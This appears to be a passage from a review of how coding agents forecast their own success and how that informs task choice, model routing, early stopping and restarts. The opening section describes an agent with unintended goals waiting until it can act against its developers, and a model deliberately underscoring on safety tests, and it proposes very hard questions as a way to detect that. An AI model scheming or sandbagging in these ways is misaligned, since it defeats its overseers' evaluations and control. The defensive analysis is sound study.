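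### Risks of accurate self-forecasts

An agent that knows when to decline is more useful wherever failure has serious consequences, including in harmful uses. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that could predict its failures would be more dangerous if misused. An agent pursuing goals its developers did not intend could also avoid acting against the developers until it was likely to succeed.

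Overconfidence currently limits these risks, but it is a weak safeguard, because recalibration can remove it and some models in the contract experiment became more cautious after only a few failures. Models' poor ability to rank tasks by their chance of success limits the risks more strongly.

Overconfidence could also expose a model that deliberately scored below its ability on a safety test. To reach a chosen score, the model would have to predict which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would miss some questions it had predicted it would get right, making its score suspiciously low. According to the companion post, this works only if the test includes questions the model cannot answer, and the post recommends including extremely difficult ones.

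## Where to spend computation: choosing tasks, switching models, stopping and retrying

Someone with hundreds of tasks, several models and a fixed budget has to decide which tasks to try first, which model to use, and what to do when a run seems to be failing.

Shi and Assunção point out that the best response to a failure depends on its cause. If the task is too hard for every available model, it makes sense to stop or ask a person. If it is too hard only for the current model, a stronger one may succeed. If the current model can solve the task but this run went wrong, a retry will probably work.

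A monitor that only recognises hard tasks would trigger retries where they are least likely to succeed. In the toy world of Shi and Assunção, an agent has a 90% chance of success on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, so 100 attempts split evenly between them produce about 45 failures on hard tasks and five on easy ones. Retrying either group of failures solves about 4.5 tasks, which makes each retry of an easy task nine times as likely to succeed.

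### Choosing which tasks to attempt

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the value of knowing which tasks are hard by replaying recorded runs under a token budget. The runs came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times each. At each turn, a policy picked a task that had not yet been solved, and the simulation drew one of that task's runs at random. It then subtracted the run's tokens from the budget and recorded whether the run had succeeded. The policy could retry a task after a failure.

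| Policy, with 2 million tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Taking tasks in turn | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking | 166.6 |
| Oracle | 172.9 |

The oracle used Qwen's true success rate on every task. Thompson sampling and the fixed ranking used estimates from another model, Laguna-XS.2, which had attempted the same tasks.

Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task, described by a Beta distribution with two parameters:

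α = 1 + λ × (other model's successes)

β = 1 + λ × (other model's failures)

The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β), and λ sets how much the borrowed results count. In this test λ was 1, so a task that Laguna had solved nine times out of ten started with α = 10 and β = 2, a mean of 83%. Before each run, the policy draws a random success rate from each task's distribution, divides it by the average number of tokens that task uses, and picks the task with the highest result. If the policy picks the example task and the run fails, the task's β rises by one and its mean falls to 77%.

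The random draws lead the policy to try some tasks whose success rates are uncertain, which lets it learn about them. The fixed ranking does not change as results come in, but it still did slightly better here, perhaps because a small budget leaves little time to benefit from learning.

Borrowing worked well because the two models' success rates on the 500 tasks were correlated at 0.86. It did not work for Qwen3-Coder's runs, where the estimates came from the older Llama agents. With 2 million tokens, Thompson sampling solved 46.1 tasks using those estimates and 52.5 when it started with no information about difficulty. The Llama agents used a different scaffold and failed 83% of their runs, compared with 52% for Qwen3-Coder, so their results could make a solvable task seem unsolvable.

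The replay also gave every policy, except taking tasks in turn, the average number of tokens each task used, calculated from the same recorded runs. Some of the threefold advantage over taking tasks in turn may therefore come from picking tasks that use few tokens rather than ones likely to succeed. A new deployment would lack these averages, and agents' own forecasts of their token use are not very accurate. The advantage was also largest at small budgets, because with enough tokens any policy reaches all the tasks the agent can solve.

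Counting solved tasks favours easy ones, but a few bugs on a real list may matter much more than the rest. Multiplying each task's chance of success by its value before dividing by cost can account for this in the ranking. If both runs cost the same, a $1,000 repair with a 20% chance of success then ranks above a $100 repair with a 90% chance.

### The gap between the best model and any model

In Shi and Assunção's data on SWE-bench Verified, the best of seven recent models solved 76.8% of the issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. It seems that a router could therefore gain up to ten percentage points over the best single model by choosing the right model for each issue.

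But luck alone can produce such a gap. Suppose model A has a 70% chance of solving any issue and model B has a 60% chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88

This is 18 points higher than A's success rate, although A is the better choice for every issue. Running A twice would give an even higher rate, 91%.

Shi and Assunção estimated how much of the real gap could be luck by simulating models with the same overall abilities on issues with the same difficulties. The simulated models ranked in the same order on every issue, so none had special strengths. The real gap was no larger than chance could produce, both for the seven models and for a larger set of 23. Switching also could not have helped with 45% of the seven models' failures, because none of the seven solved those issues.

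They then trained a router to choose a model for each new issue from its text. Using the router solved 0.41 percentage points more issues than using the best single model, with a 95% interval from −1.83 to 2.85. The router used simple text features, so a better one might gain more. But in the repeated runs by two Llama models, even choosing the model that had done better on earlier runs of the same issue gained only 0.09 points on later runs.

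Some models have special strengths. When the weaker Llama model did better on an issue in one half of the runs, it did better again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. However, this happened on only about 15 of the 522 issues.

Sending every failure to a second model gained much more, 6.91 points (interval 4.67 to 9.15). The second model was the same for every issue, so the gain came from the extra attempt rather than from matching models to issues.

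This result assumes that someone can tell exactly which runs have failed. The second model solved about 30% of the tasks that the best model failed. If a detector catches only half of the failures and also sends 10% of the successes to the second model, which solves 90% of those, the gain is about 2.7 points instead of 6.9. The reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments would probably have done worse than this detector, since their AUROCs on finished patches were between 0.51 and 0.64.

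*Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) supports choosing a model for each task. In its experiments with eight frontier models, the best model varied between coding tasks, and always using the strongest model overall did worse than an oracle that picked the best one for each task. Luck could contribute to both findings. But these experiments covered several kinds of coding work, while Shi and Assunção studied only repairs to Python projects. Models may differ more between kinds of work than between similar repairs.

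### Switching to a cheaper model

Even if one model is the best choice for every task, a cheaper one may be good enough for many of them. Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, compared which tasks different models solved on three software benchmarks. The strongest models solved most of the tasks that the weaker ones solved, with an overlap of 77% to 94%. No router they tested reliably solved more tasks than the strongest model alone, so they tried to match its success rate at a lower cost.

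In one system, a small model explores the repository and writes about a page of notes. A router then chooses one of four larger models to make the repair, and that model receives the notes. The evaluation covered 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 149 | $0.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 with notes | 159 | $0.23 |
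| Router with notes | 159 | $0.23 |

The router matched Opus at less than a fifth of the cost, but it sent 263 of the 266 tasks to Kimi. Sending all of them to Kimi with the notes worked equally well, so the router's forecasts contributed nothing here. The benefit of the notes is also uncertain, because they had no statistically significant effect on any of the four models in a controlled test on 99 other tasks.

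Lugoloobi and colleagues report savings of up to 70% from routing maths problems with their probes. The router had five options: two small models based on Qwen, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. For each problem, it chose the option with the highest value of

p − λc

Here p is the probe's forecast of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems.

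| Option | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |

With λ at 0.1, the router matched the accuracy of high reasoning at 69% lower cost. But always using medium reasoning would have saved 71% and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. Most of the saving therefore came from avoiding an expensive setting that hardly helped, and avoiding it doesn't require a forecast for each problem.

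The last row is better evidence for the probes. The router ignored cost, yet it was more accurate than any single option and 35% cheaper than high reasoning. It chose before it had any answers, so it could not select whichever option was right by chance. The options must have had different strengths, and the probes detected some of them.

The benefit varied between problem sets. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the router matched the best option at 37% lower cost, but that set has only 30 problems. On the school problems in GSM8K, always using one of the Qwen models was as accurate as routing and slightly cheaper.

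These savings are compatible with the tiny gain that Shi and Assunção found, because their router was designed only to raise the success rate. On MATH, the most expensive option cost 12 times as much as the cheapest and was only nine points more accurate, so there was much more room to save money than to improve accuracy. The maths router also had access to the models' activations, and it selected models for single questions, while an agent's result depends on many later steps.

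### Trying the cheap model first

An attempt that takes little computation can replace a forecast. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that gives each task to a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and passes it to the much larger GLM-4.7 if the small model fails or runs out of time. On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the system used 16.4% less processor time than the large model alone without lowering the success rate.

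A router that used human estimates of each task's difficulty saved 17.9%, so knowing the difficulty in advance added only 1.5 points over trying the small model first on every task. The simulation had one run per model and task, and a real system would also need to detect when the small model finishes on time with a bad patch. The cascade is also slower, because some tasks go through both models.

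*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts each task with a cheap model. After three steps, a predictor reads what the model has done and estimates whether it will succeed. If success looks unlikely, a strong model starts again from the original issue. For both pairs of models tested on SWE-bench Verified, this gave a better trade-off between cost and success than routers that read only the issue.

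This is compatible with the finding that early steps barely distinguish good runs from bad ones. The router only needs information about the task to choose a model, and inspecting the code may show that a short request involves several modules. Son and colleagues also prove that access to these steps can never make an ideal router's choice worse. The proof excludes the cost of the extra steps, although their experiments include it.

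The savings also depend on how researchers count costs. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that several routing studies, including *SWE-Router*, ignore the discount on recently read text. A system that hands a long record to a new model partway through a run loses this discount, because the new model hasn't read any of it before.

### Stopping runs early

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used their replay to test whether stopping bad runs would free enough tokens to solve more tasks. They used Laguna's runs on 250 tasks, with difficulty estimates from Qwen. Their version of the Automata monitor could stop a run after five turns, and the simulation counted only the tokens used up to that point.

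Stopping runs without using difficulty estimates solved no more tasks than taking tasks in turn, and 17 to 49 fewer than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling lowered the average number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, but these differences could be due to chance.

They then simulated better monitors to find out how good one would have to be to increase the number of solved tasks. It needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors at this stage scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On Qwen3-Coder's runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

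The requirement is probably so high because an agent that chooses its tasks well will have few failures to stop. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on each task it attempts, and a monitor stops half of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. In 100 runs, the monitor stops five that would have failed and nine that would have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues' monitor for FailFast–RestartSmart gave better results. For Qwen3.6-27B, it saved about a fifth of the tokens, but it also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, so the success rate would fall by about three points from 66.6%. Tokens per solved task would still fall by about 16%.

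Timing may explain part of the difference between the two results. This monitor waits for 20 steps, when there is more evidence about the run, while the one in the replay acted after five turns. Wang and colleagues also used a different comparison, letting every run finish, and some of the reduction in computation may have come from recognising hard tasks. With a good forecast, the agent could have avoided those tasks without starting them, and Thompson sampling had such forecasts in the replay.

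### Restarting from scratch

Stopping a run can also free tokens for a new attempt at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated this with recorded runs by four agents. After 20,000 tokens, a predictor scored each run, and the policy restarted the half with the lowest scores. Each original run and its replacement shared a limit of 75,000 tokens, so a replacement counted only if it succeeded within the remaining 55,000.

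| Agent | Success if every run continues | Success with restarts | Gain over random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | −0.5 points |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | +2.0 points |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | +0.8 points |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | −0.7 points |

For the two Qwen3.5 agents, restarting the runs with low scores worked better than restarting the same number at random. The predictor could recognise only hard tasks, so this result is not evidence that it could recognise bad runs.

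Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on a hard task if it continues and 3% if it restarts, while on an easy task the chances are 80% and 50%. Restarting then lowers the chance of success by two points on the hard task and 30 on the easy one. A policy that mostly restarts hard tasks therefore does better than one that restarts at random, even if it uses no information about individual runs. For the agent with the largest gain, the choice of which tasks to restart accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points, and the choice of which runs to restart within a task accounted for only 0.24.

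Letting every run continue was better than either kind of restart for all four agents. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, token limit and restart rule. Seven of the others were ties, and in the last one restarting gained less than 0.01 points while using more tokens.

Restarts help SAT solvers because a lucky run can finish very quickly. Coding agents rarely have such short runs. At least 91% of the runs in these data needed more than 30,000 tokens, and a replacement run has to find the relevant code again.

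### Keeping the old edits

Wang and colleagues avoided some of this waste by saving the code changes from the stopped run. The new run can inspect, apply or ignore these changes, which its instructions describe as unverified. They left out the old conversation because summaries of the failed attempt tended to lead the new run into the same mistakes.

For these restarts, the researchers used a more sensitive alarm, which stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Of every 1,000 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped about 388, of which 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded. The table shows approximate outcomes for these runs, calculated from the published rates.

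| Result per 1,000 runs | Restart from scratch | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failures turned into successes | 46 | 66 |
| Successes turned into failures | 44 | 14 |
| Net gain | 2 | 52 |

The saved edits helped most with false alarms. If a run was already close to a correct fix, its replacement could often finish the fix from those edits. Restarting with the saved edits raised the overall success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for restarting from scratch.

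Both studies found that restarting from scratch is not worthwhile. It did more harm in the simulation by Srinivasan and colleagues because the original and new runs shared one token limit, whereas Wang and colleagues gave the new run its own limit.

That extra budget is also the method's main drawback. Restarting with the old edits used 43.8% more tokens overall, even after counting the tokens saved by stopping runs. Per 1,000 tasks, restarting solved 52 more tasks but used enough extra tokens for about 438 ordinary runs. Using those tokens for first attempts at 438 other tasks of similar difficulty would solve about 290. Under a fixed budget, restarts of this kind make sense mainly when few promising tasks remain untried, or when the failed tasks are much more valuable than the new ones.
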